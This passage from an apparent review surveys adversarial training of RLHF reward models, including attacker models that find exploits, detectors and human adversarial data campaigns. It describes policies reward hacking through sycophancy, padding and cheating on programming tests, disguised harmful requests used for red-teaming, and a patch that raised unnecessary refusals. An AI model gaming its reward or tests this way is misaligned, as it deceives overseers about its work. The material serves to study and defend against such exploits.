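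### Pairing each exploit with an ordinary response

Bukharin and colleagues pair each exploit, as the rejected response, with a preferred response that the reference policy wrote for the same prompt. To keep out poor answers, they require the preferred response to score above the reference policy's average on the target reward model. It must also score below the exploit, so the target model ranks every new pair wrongly.

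They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch on the combined data. They don't have the labels checked, because the attack succeeds so often that they consider further annotation unnecessary. They then attack the new model and repeat the procedure, stopping after two rounds.

A thousand pairs can have a large effect because the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the two scores in a pair apart hardest when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The strength of the push is 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. A pair ranked wrongly by 2 points gets a push of 0.88, about seven times the 0.12 for a pair ranked correctly by 2 points.

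### Longer useful training for three times the compute

Bukharin and colleagues tested the method by training policies on the new reward models. In the experiment on real preference data, language-model judges and a 70-billion-parameter reward model graded the policies on 128 held-out prompts. The policy trained with the adversarially trained reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as the policy trained with an ordinary reward model.

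In the synthetic experiment, where a gold model measured quality, retraining the reward model raised the policy's peak quality only slightly. The main benefit was that quality fell much less after the peak. A developer who could measure true quality throughout the run could get nearly as good a policy without retraining by stopping at the peak. Retraining is more valuable when the developer sees only a rising reward score and doesn't know when to stop.

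The improvement barely shows on RewardBench, an ordinary benchmark, where the overall score rose from 83.29 to 83.99. Accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose from 61.2 to 64.0 percent, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 97.2 to 96.1 percent. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench to decide which training checkpoints to keep, so it isn't an independent test.

The whole two-round procedure took 672 A100 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional RLHF. Training a reward model takes 32 GPU-hours, and training either a policy or an attacker takes 192. The total covers three reward models, two attackers and the final policy, but not the second reward model that the attack needs.

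In the synthetic experiment, policies did best when the reward model's data included around 1,000 adversarial pairs. Adding more pairs made the policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to overfitting on exploits with too little variety. The way they build the pairs might add to the problem, because the preferred response always comes from the reference policy and the rejected one from the attacker. A reward model can therefore rank these pairs correctly by recognising which policy wrote each response, without learning much about quality.

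### Adding good responses that score too low

REFORM, Pathmanathan and Huang's method, corrects both scores that are too high and scores that are too low. It starts with the 5 percent of training pairs that have the lowest loss, the ones the reward model ranks correctly with the most confidence. Although these pairs need the least correction, Pathmanathan and Huang cite earlier evidence that low-loss examples strongly influence what a reward model learns. The pairs are also a demanding test, because a variant of a response must overcome a large score gap to reverse the ranking.

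For each selected pair, the search writes a low-scoring version of the preferred response and a high-scoring version of the rejected one. REFORM keeps a variant only if it reverses the ranking, and adds it with the correct label:

- the new good response, preferred to the original rejected response
- the original preferred response, preferred to the new bad response

The clumsy refusal to help with a cyberattack, for instance, would enter the data as better than the instructions for carrying it out.

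The Anthropic Helpful-Harmless training set grew from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs, and the BeaverTails set grew from 73,907 to 81,297. Both increases are almost exactly 10 percent, which is the growth expected if every selected pair produced two variants and the filter removed none. The reported sizes may therefore be upper limits.

Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell slightly, from 63.28 to 62.69 percent on Helpful-Harmless and from 68.75 to 67.01 percent on BeaverTails. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs and could easily be due to chance. Training from scratch on the combined data was essential to preserving accuracy. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned the existing BeaverTails reward model on the new pairs alone, accuracy dropped to 51.51 percent, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty on changes to the model's internal representation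 raised it only to 52.32 percent.

The robustness test used a language model to make test responses wordier or more repetitive, misspell harmful words, or put them in capitals. On average, these changes harmed the retrained models' rankings less than those of ordinary reward models, except when words were put in capitals. In one example, the original model scored a preferred answer 4.6 and an extremely wordy version of it −15.4. The retrained model seems to have given them 3.8 and 4.5. (The paper labels these scores "rejected reward", presumably by mistake.) This is a great improvement, but the wordy version now scores higher than the plain one, so retraining may have overcorrected.

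This test altered the preferred responses, so it measures whether good answers keep their scores, but not whether bad ones still score too highly. In downstream tests, policies optimised with the new reward model were about as readable as before and slightly less harmful according to Gemini, whether the researchers used best-of-16 sampling or either of two training methods. But they stopped the reinforcement learning runs early, so the results don't show whether retraining the reward model delays over-optimisation.

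### Scaling the reward with a detector

Retraining happens once, before the policy starts learning. Beigi and colleagues instead leave the reward model unchanged and check every response during policy training with the classifier that their attacker had learned to evade. The classifier is a small network that takes the reward model's last hidden layer as input and outputs A, the estimated probability that a response is genuinely good.

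The classifier's positive examples are preferred responses from the original data. Its negative examples come from the attacker, but some of the attacker's high-scoring responses are good, so Beigi and colleagues rank them by

suspicion = (1 − C) · G

G is how far the attacker's response outscores the preferred response, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C measures whether, inside the reward model, the attacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does. Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the attacker's 4, so G is 2. If C is 0.9, the suspicion is 0.2, and the attacker's response is probably just a better answer. If C is 0.2, the suspicion rises to 1.6.

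During policy training, the classifier's output multiplies the score:

reward = r(x, y) · A^γ

The exponent γ sets how sharply the reward is reduced. Beigi and colleagues use 2 for sycophancy and length, and 3 for cheating on programming tests. The classifier's average output was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a response scored 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its reward, and one scored 0.21 keeps 4 percent.

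Multiplication works only if scores are positive. An exploit with a score of −2 and an A of 0.21 would get a reward of about −0.09, which is higher than its original score. The scores' zero point is arbitrary, so anyone using this method has to rescale them to be positive first.

The table shows results for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B, with a separate experiment for each problem. Helpfulness comes from the sycophancy experiment, and the last column is the share of programs that passed held-out tests.

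| Reward used for training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Cheating on code (%) | Correct programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Original reward model | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Retrained on Adv-RM's exploits | 47.6 | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Retrained on this attacker's exploits | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
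| Original model with classifier | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The last two rows use the same attacker, so comparing them shows what the classifier adds beyond the exploits. Retraining achieves most of the reduction in sycophancy and length, and the classifier makes its largest difference on code. The classifier also preserves almost all of the helpfulness, whereas retraining loses nearly 9 points. The comparison may be unfair to retraining, because the paper describes that baseline as fine-tuning, and REFORM's results show that fine-tuning on exploits without the original data can give very poor results.

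The classifier's accuracy is uncertain. In one test, it flagged 6.8 percent of genuine responses and missed 8.6 percent of exploits related to sycophancy. Also for sycophancy, the chance that it rates a random genuine response above a random exploit was 82 percent. On a single set of responses, these error rates would imply a chance of at least 85 percent. The two results must therefore come from different tests, and the error rates probably come from the easier one.

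Beigi and colleagues freeze the classifier during policy training, so the combined reward is another fixed target that a policy could learn to exploit. They argue that the classifier has already faced an attacker that tries harder to evade it than an ordinary policy would. The method also requires access to the reward model's internals and took about 72 hours on eight A40 processors.

### Repairing the policy as well

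A policy may have already learned bad behavior that a better reward model won't remove until the policy is trained again. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues) looks for failures in the policy and the reward model at once. A language model combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a harmful request that sounds legitimate, such as a forensic expert's question about how to fake a video for a courtroom demonstration. It also writes one harmful answer and one safe answer. The policy then answers the same request, and an LLM judge grades how harmful the policy's answer is.

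How an exploit is used in retraining depends on which model failed. If the reward model overrates a harmful answer, the pair of harmful and safe answers goes into its training data. If the policy writes a harmful answer, the request goes into the policy's training prompts. When both models fail on the same request, Liang and colleagues use the case to retrain both. They repair the reward model first, since a flawed reward model would reinforce the behaviour they want to remove.

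They tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The full run took 13 hours on eight A100s, including nine hours to find 4,000 failures. The policy's rate of safe responses on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, rose from 75 to 95 percent. The same two-stage repair with about 10,800 pairs of general safety data reached 88 percent.

Repairing the reward model probably accounts for part of that gain. The policy reached 86 percent when Liang and colleagues trained it on 3,000 discovered requests with the original reward model. The full method, which uses the repaired reward model, reached 91 percent with 2,000 examples, though these runs weren't designed as a direct comparison.

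On RewardBench, the repaired model's overall score rose from 94.8 to 95.5. Its accuracy rose from 78.7 to 94.8 percent on one set of requests that a model should refuse, but fell from 95.2 to 93.4 percent on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Liang and colleagues had included extra data to discourage unnecessary refusals. Without it, the policy wrongly refused 19 percent of such requests instead of 10. So even correctly labelled failures can make a reward model underrate good answers if they all teach it to prefer refusing.

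### What a wrong label teaches

A wrong label causes that damage directly. Suppose a reward model correctly scores an answer with a worked example 2 points above an ordinary answer. If the checker wrongly judges the first answer to be bad, that answer enters the training data as an exploit, and the new model learns to score worked examples lower. The pair also produces a large gradient, because it contradicts what the model learns about worked examples from the rest of the data.

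A reward model generalises from its labels, so if a good answer is mislabelled as an exploit, the model may underrate every other answer of that kind. If it scores worked examples half a point lower and the KL penalty's weight β is 0.1, the policy's odds of writing one fall by a factor of about 150. Developers would find this hard to notice from the policy's outputs, which would only be plainer than they could have been.

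Searches for exploits are prone to this mistake because they also pick up the checker's errors. Human annotators judged 83 and 79 percent of Adv-RM's attacks on the two Nemotron models to be successful. At those rates, 1,000 unchecked pairs would include roughly 200 in which the "exploit" was not clearly worse than the other response. Pairs of about equal quality do less damage than reversed ones, but they still teach the reward model a difference in quality that doesn't exist.

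Beigi and colleagues found that only 71 percent of their attacker's outputs were exploits when verified. When they trained the classifier without the suspicion filter, the resulting policies cheated on 27.9 percent of programming tasks, compared with 18.4 percent with the filter. When they instead chose the negative examples using each task's own measure of success, the rate was 19.8 percent, so the filter worked about as well as reliable labels.

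People could also check the pairs, and checking 1,000 is a small job compared with ranking responses to tens of thousands of prompts, as InstructGPT's labellers did. Checkers would catch many good responses mislabelled as exploits, but they would probably also accept some persuasive wrong answers.

### Comparison with methods that need no attacker

Some methods make reward models more robust without searching for exploits at all. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, reuse responses from other prompts. If 80 percent of preferred responses in a dataset are the longer ones, a reward model can reach 80 percent accuracy by counting tokens. Mixing prompts and responses breaks this shortcut, using two rules for the new labels:

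- A response written for the prompt beats a response written for another prompt.
- Two responses written for other prompts tie.

A long, well-formatted answer to the wrong question now loses to a short answer to the right one, and length alone can't determine which of two irrelevant answers wins. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, RewardBench accuracy rose from 80.61 to 84.15 percent. A policy trained on the new model's preferences won 52.49 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that adjusts for answer length, up from 33.46 percent.

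These labels can be wrong too. Liu and colleagues assume that the rejected response to a prompt is still acceptable, because a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. In safety data, the rejected response may be instructions for a crime, and the first rule would label it as better than a polite refusal of a different harmful request.

Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation changes the training loss without changing the data. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* attributes over-optimisation mainly to hidden states whose sizes vary too much, which produces extreme scores. The method pushes the scores in each training batch to sum to zero, so an extreme score increases the loss unless others balance it. Adding it to 8-billion-parameter reward models improved accuracy by more than 5 percent on complex preference tasks. In policy training, it shortened outputs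 by 40 percent and raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 7 percent.

The benefit may depend on the setting. *BaseReward* (2025) tested a similar penalty on each pair of scores, using reward models that handle images as well as text, but left it out of the final training recipe. Other approaches have done well without an attacker. The regularised reward model in *reWordBench* (2025) was more robust to altered inputs and led to better outputs than one trained the ordinary way. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) generates synthetic pairs that separate real causes of quality from superficial features.

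Bukharin and colleagues compared RRM with their own method, Adv-RM. RRM was a strong baseline, but policy training was much more stable with Adv-RM. RRM did well even though irrelevant answers had never fooled their target reward model. It probably helps by weakening general shortcuts such as length, but it cannot find a flaw specific to one reward model, such as a high score for text without punctuation. Bukharin and colleagues point out that the two methods can be combined. Pathmanathan and Huang also report better average robustness than RRM, with 46,790 training pairs on Helpful-Harmless, compared with RRM's 340,296.

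Training an attacker is easier to justify when many policies share a reward model. Adv-RM adds 448 GPU-hours to a single RLHF run of 224, tripling the total, but it would add only 40 percent to the total for five such runs. It is also more worthwhile for long training runs, where a policy has time to find unusual exploits and developers can't easily tell when quality has peaked. For a single short run, starting with RRM or a regularisation penalty takes less compute.

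## What did human adversarial data collection achieve?

Researchers retrained other models on deliberately found failures before they applied the idea to reward models. From 2019, they ran campaigns to find failures in classifiers and question-answering systems. People wrote inputs that the model would misjudge, other people checked the labels, and the researchers retrained the model and repeated the process. Automated probing of reward models follows the same procedure, except that a program writes the inputs.

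### Three rounds against an offensive-language classifier

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a classifier that flagged offensive comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would mark as safe. They could earn up to five points per session, with two attempts at each point. After every 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on everything collected so far. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one.

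The average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Profanity appeared in 18 percent of the offensive messages that other workers wrote with no classifier to fool, compared with 1 to 3 percent in the adversarial rounds. Workers who had to fool the classifier used more negation, figures of speech and allusions that require world knowledge.

Dinan and colleagues also trained a classifier on an equal number of the ordinary offensive messages. They compared the classifiers by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On held-out adversarial messages, the adversarially trained classifier scored 67.6 and the other scored 41.8. But adversarial training also lowered F1 on the original Wikipedia comments from 83.3 to 78.0, while training on the ordinary messages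 lowered it only to 82.1.

In a fourth round, workers wrote replies within a conversation, and their average score rose again, to 2.89. For example, one person says they love to read, and the reply is "reading the menu doesnt count". The classifier had learned only from single messages, so three rounds of repair had not prepared it for insults that depend on context. The size of the setback is unclear because the paper also reports that 76.8 percent of messages in this round got past both classifiers. With two attempts per point, that rate should have produced a score of about 4.7.

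### How many claimed failures were real

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger campaign that produced about 163,000 training examples. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a sentence about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Writers received a passage and a label, and had to write a sentence that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. They saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and had up to five attempts per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people then checked each apparent model error, and a third settled disagreements.

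| Round | Model under attack | Model disagreed with the writer (%) | Checkers confirmed the model's error (%) | Median time per confirmed error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7 | 18.3 | 125 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6 | 8.1 | 189 |
| 3 | RoBERTa | 17.5 | 8.6 | 157 |

The third round added harder material such as news and fiction. On Wikipedia passages alone, its confirmed error rate was 6.9 percent.

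Checkers confirmed 62 percent of the apparent failures in the first round but only about half in the next two. A drop like this is likely when the model improves, because the writers' own mistakes account for more of the disagreements as the model makes fewer errors. Checking therefore becomes more important as the search gets harder. Nie and colleagues found that confirmed failures were much more useful for training than unchecked ones, especially in the later rounds.

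Retraining reduced the failures that writers had already found, but the writers kept finding new ones. After training on the second round's data, RoBERTa's accuracy on that round's test set rose from 19.3 to 44.3 percent. On the third round's test set, the same model scored 20.4 percent, below the 33 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy on ordinary test sets hardly changed, because the training data still included ordinary examples.

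These failures were less specific to one model than Adv-RM's exploits were. In the later rounds, writers tested each attempt on a model drawn at random from several with different random seeds. Accuracy was still below chance, although the other models should have classified most of the sentences correctly if writers had found only the quirks of the model they were testing.

*Dynabench* (2021) introduced an open web platform for running such campaigns on several tasks. The platform was mainly meant to replace fixed benchmarks, which models were mastering within a few years. Two later studies used it to test whether adversarial data is better for training, and their results seem to contradict each other.

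### Two studies that seem to disagree

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 741 workers to three groups that wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages. One group tried to fool the model BERT, another tried to fool the model ELECTRA, and the third wrote without a model. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions, and workers in the first two groups earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled their model.

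The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each source. RoBERTa scored 6 to 9 points higher on earlier adversarial test sets when trained on questions that fooled BERT. On 12 other question-answering datasets, however, adversarial data usually gave worse results, and BERT did significantly worse on nine. The table shows the percentage of questions that BERT answered exactly right on three of these datasets.

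| Source of the 11,300 training questions | HotpotQA | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers trying to fool BERT, successes only | 27.2 | 42.6 | 16.1 |
| Workers trying to fool BERT, random sample | 37.5 | 51.9 | 24.7 |
| Workers without a model | 41.2 | 56.4 | 28.6 |

Asking workers to fool the model made their questions somewhat worse for training, and keeping only the questions that succeeded made the data much worse. Kaushik and colleagues think the bonus for fooling the model encouraged workers to repeat whatever worked. In a held-out sample of 1,130 questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in the ordinary sample. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers asked fewer questions about them.

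Wrong labels may have added to the damage. The researchers had only about a fifth of the questions checked, and a question with a wrong answer key is especially likely to count as a success.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round of data collection was too few. They ran 20 rounds for natural language inference, using only ten passages. One group of workers wrote sentences without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each round. Researchers wrote about 1,000 test sentences on the same passages without trying to fool a model.

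For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best accuracy. By round 20, data from attacks on the updated model gave 84.4 percent accuracy, with 26 percent fewer errors than ordinary data, which implies about 79 percent accuracy for ordinary data. Human accuracy was 93.2 percent. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still consider them the better value in a long campaign.

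| | Kaushik and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1 | 20 |
| Model under attack | Fixed | Fixed for one group, updated for another |
| Training passages | 3,412 (BERT experiment) | 10 |
| Training examples per passage | About 3 | About 700 |
| Share of examples checked | About 20% | 100% |
| Main test | Other datasets | New sentences about the same passages |

The number of rounds explains part of the difference, since ordinary data also did better in the early rounds of the longer study. Updating the model helped too, because it stopped old tricks from earning a bonus, and sentences became more complex over time only in the group that faced an updated model. But by the end, even attacks on the fixed model produced better data than ordinary writing, so the number of examples per passage probably mattered as well. A set of 700 examples can include both the unusual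 cases and enough of the ordinary ones.

The choice of test may matter most. Wallace and colleagues also tried two outside datasets, where all three groups' data gave similar accuracy, no better than the starting model's. So neither study found that adversarial data improved performance on unrelated, non-adversarial material. Their results still differ on whether it does harm. Mixing in ordinary data limits the harm. When Kaushik and colleagues added 23,100 existing questions to each training set, the gap on SQuAD between the successful attacks and the ordinary questions shrank from 13.8 to 9.4 points.

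### An injury classifier and the people who attacked it

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, wanted a classifier that would almost never fail. A language model wrote the next sentence of a fan-fiction story, and the classifier had to reject any sentence that introduced an injury. They chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them. They could also make the classifier strict enough to reject about a quarter of harmless sentences, because the generator could write another and readers liked the accepted sentences about as much as unfiltered ones.

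The researchers attacked the classifier in three ways and retrained it after each. Contractors first wrote passages containing injuries that the classifier missed. GPT-3 then paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still missed. This produced 12,500 more training examples from about 1,500 handwritten ones. Finally, contractors used a tool to help them rewrite injurious passages, which added another 4,900 examples.

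The tool highlighted the words where the gradient of the classifier's score was largest. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements from a language model, sorted by how much each would lower the injury score. This resembles greedy coordinate gradient search, except that a person chooses the replacements and makes sure the passage still describes someone getting hurt. In one recorded session, 23 minutes of editing lowered the score of a passage about searching through bodies from 0.67 to 0.002.

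The table gives the average number of minutes contractors needed to find a failure, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Method | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

Training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure with either method, but the average was still less than an hour. Most examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so its failures came mostly from old weaknesses that retraining had not fixed.

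A test on 100,033 randomly sampled passages could not detect this improvement. Of these passages, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of them. That is too few misses to reveal even a halving of the true failure rate.

The search times depend on who is searching. The contractors mostly found indirect injuries, such as a hint that a character's father had already died. One of the researchers used the same tool for about an hour and found a much more blatant failure, a sentence that began "His heart exploded, and he died instantly" and continued with advice about camouflaged ships. Obvious failures may therefore remain even when contractors take longer to find failures.

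Some of the examples the contractors found may not have been failures. By mistake, the people labelling the test examples had no "unsure" option, so many borderline cases counted as injuries. Labellers disagreed about 10.2 percent of the adversarial examples but only 0.4 percent of the ordinary ones. Contractors produced more borderline cases against the stronger classifiers, so the time needed to find a clear injury probably rose by more than the table shows.

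Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model as the attacker, rewarding it when two classifiers disagreed. Often the classifiers disagreed because one wrongly flagged a harmless sentence, and the attacker's sentences had little variety. Adv-RM later used a similar signal with much more success.

### What carries over to reward models

When the classifier accepts text describing an injury, the error is much like a reward model overrating a bad response. Nie and colleagues expected their procedure to work for ranking as well as classification, so a person could write a bad response that the reward model scores above a good one, and checkers could compare the two.

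A clear advantage of human writers is that they usually know what is wrong with a response, because they put the fault there. They also find failures that are easy to interpret, such as missing an insult or an implied death, and these suggest what other examples to collect.

The disadvantage of human attackers is that they find few exploits. At 26 minutes each, the 1,000 or so exploits that Bukharin and colleagues added to their training data would take people about 430 hours to find. An attacker model trained for Adv-RM can generate that many with little extra computation.

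People also search differently from an optimiser. They try ideas that make sense to them, so they would probably never write 2,000 tokens of programming terms. Ziegler and colleagues' contractors could submit an example as soon as its score fell below a threshold, and had no reason to lower the score further. A policy is rewarded for every further rise in the score, and it makes far more attempts. Even a run of 300 steps, at 256 responses per step, produces 76,800 responses.

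The injury classifier's task was also easier than a reward model's. It only filtered the generator's sentences, and it rejected 50 to 60 percent of them. This made an accepted sentence a little over twice as common on average, so a failure that the generator rarely wrote usually stayed rare. Training on a reward can make an overrated response thousands of times more common, so a reward model can be unsafe to train against even if people need hours to find a failure.

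## Does repeated patching converge?

Developers can retrain a reward model on its exploits, attack the new version, and repeat until the attacker finds nothing. The process converges if it ends with a reward model that has no exploits. So far, researchers have shown that patching can defeat a particular attacker, which is a much weaker result.

### Patching as a game

The attacker looks for the pair of responses that the reward model misjudges most, and the developer chooses the reward model r that makes this worst error as small as possible:

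minimise over r: the maximum of r(x, A) − r(x, B), over all prompts x and all pairs in which B is better than A

If the maximum is below zero, the better response always scores higher, so there are no exploits under the pair definition. Nobody knows the true quality of every response, so developers can only approximate a solution by alternating between attacks and retraining.

In theory, repeated patching could always converge. There are finitely many responses of a given length, so if every round permanently corrected at least one error and added none, the errors would run out. But Adv-RM adds only about 1,000 pairs per round, a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so for patching to work in practice, each round must also correct the reward model's scores for a vast number of responses that nobody has found.

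The attacker must also find an error whenever one exists. Real attackers often don't, because both reinforcement learning and greedy token search can get stuck.

Repeated patching can converge only if the reward model is able to represent the correction. Suppose the model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word, while quality peaks at 200 words. If it adds points, it overrates padded answers, and if it subtracts them, it overrates curt ones, so each patch brings back the error the last one removed. Large networks are far more flexible, but they still have to learn the right rule from their training examples.

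Finally, new patches must not undo earlier ones. Keeping the old data in the training set largely prevents this, as it did for REFORM, though a patch can still cause errors that the old data don't cover.

### Adv-RM's attack stopped working

The best evidence for convergence comes from Bukharin and colleagues, who attacked each retrained reward model with the same method. The attack's success rate, as judged by DeepSeek-R1, fell over successive rounds, and after two rounds the attack no longer worked. Two rounds also produced the best policies, and continuing gave minimal gain.

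This shows that the reward model resists one kind of attacker, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that always starts from the same weights. A larger attacker, or one with different starting weights, might still succeed.

The attack could also stop working without the target reward model's scores becoming more accurate. Each patch labels as bad the responses that only the second reward model scored low, which trains the target to agree with the second model. Once they agree, the attacker has little left to find, even if both are wrong.

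The finding that later rounds add little depends on grades from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. That model can also be exploited, so its grades may not reflect some differences between the policies.

### Patched Go programs lose to new attackers

The board game Go is a useful comparison because the attacker either wins or loses, so nobody has to judge whether an attack worked. The best Go programs are also far stronger than any person, and the attacker can only make legal moves. Patching should therefore be easier in Go than for a reward model.

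*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a cyclic attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer's help. In response, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from hand-written positions of this kind, and the patched program stopped losing to the original attacker.

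In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against the patched versions. They also ran nine rounds of patching themselves. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18 percent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo.

The table shows how often new attackers won. "Search" is the number of visits, a measure of how much KataGo searches before each move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with 64 visits.

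| KataGo's defence | New attacker | Search | Attacker's wins (%) | Attacker's training compute, as a share of KataGo's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91 | 6 |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56 | – |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
| Nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81 | Under 5 |

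With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones, so the patches did not undo one another. But KataGo did not learn to defend against cyclic attacks in general. The new attackers mostly used the same trick with a ring of a different size or different stones inside it. To a person, these variations are subtle and no harder to defend against. Tseng and colleagues also tried replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, and cyclic attacks beat that too.

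The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position.

In the fifth, sixth and eighth of the nine rounds, the attacker did relatively poorly against the version of KataGo it had trained against, which on its own could have looked like convergence. But the ninth attacker beat all of these versions, even when they searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training and that KataGo was no more robust in those rounds. The same could be true of Adv-RM's attacker after two rounds.

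Patching still helped somewhat, since the final KataGo was harder to beat than the original when both searched heavily. The comparison with reward models is also imperfect. The Go attackers could run KataGo's network to predict its replies, and they trained only to beat it. An ordinary policy gets only scores from the reward model, and a KL penalty usually keeps it close to the model it started from.

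### When fixing one bias makes another worse

A patch can fix its target and still leave the policy no better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies patches that make a reward model rely less on one feature, such as length. The policy may then exploit a correlated feature instead, which the paper calls reward bias substitution. Adversarial training is a patch of this kind when it reduces the reward for a feature such as missing punctuation.

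In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on scores from a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

They used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four runs for each.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
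| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and the length would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in trivia accuracy. It is less clear that accuracy fell because the policy shifted from longer answers to more confident ones. Confidence rose only slightly, and the penalty was heavy, taking about 16 points off a 204-token answer, so it may have harmed the answers directly.

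Correlations that could cause substitution are easy to find. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter. Penalising length could therefore encourage sycophancy, although it had no significant effect on sycophancy in the training experiment.

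They classify a patch by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the patched reward. A feature is spurious if it is unrelated to true quality once the prompt and the other features are known.

| True quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral substitution |
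| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They add a further category, audit-distribution sensitivity, for patches whose outcome depends on which outputs the developer used to measure the bias.

### Why a fixed test set can't tell these outcomes apart

Researchers usually test a patch on an audit distribution, a fixed set of outputs that doesn't come from the policies they will train. The theory uses a simple patch:

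patched score = r(x, y) − g · f(x, y)

Here f is the feature, such as length, and g is its weight in the linear formula that best approximates the score on the audit distribution. On outputs from that distribution, the patch makes this weight exactly zero and leaves the other features' weights unchanged, so it always passes a test for f there. A trained policy writes different outputs, and the features may be related differently in them.

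Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from the audit distribution can reliably distinguish successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the true quality of every audited output. To prove it, they keep the audit distribution, both rewards and β fixed, and construct four reference policies, each leading to a different outcome.

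Suppose a response has three features (length, confidence and accuracy), the score is their sum, and true quality is accuracy alone. In the reference policy's outputs, each feature is normally distributed with variance 1. With β = 1, training raises each feature's average by its covariance with the score. Removing length from the score therefore lowers each feature's trained average by its covariance with length.

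| Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and accuracy | Effect of patch on confidence | Effect of patch on accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The covariances are properties of the reference policy, so they don't affect any result on the audit distribution. Knowing the true quality of the audited outputs doesn't reveal how the features are related in the outputs that training will reinforce.

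The theorem assumes that the policy gives one response per prompt and reaches the exact optimum of KL-penalised training. Scores, true quality and features must be bounded on the reference policy's outputs. No feature may be redundant, and each must be able to change while the others stay fixed. Lamparth and colleagues admit that this last condition often fails for real text. For example, a very short response has no room for many exclamation marks.

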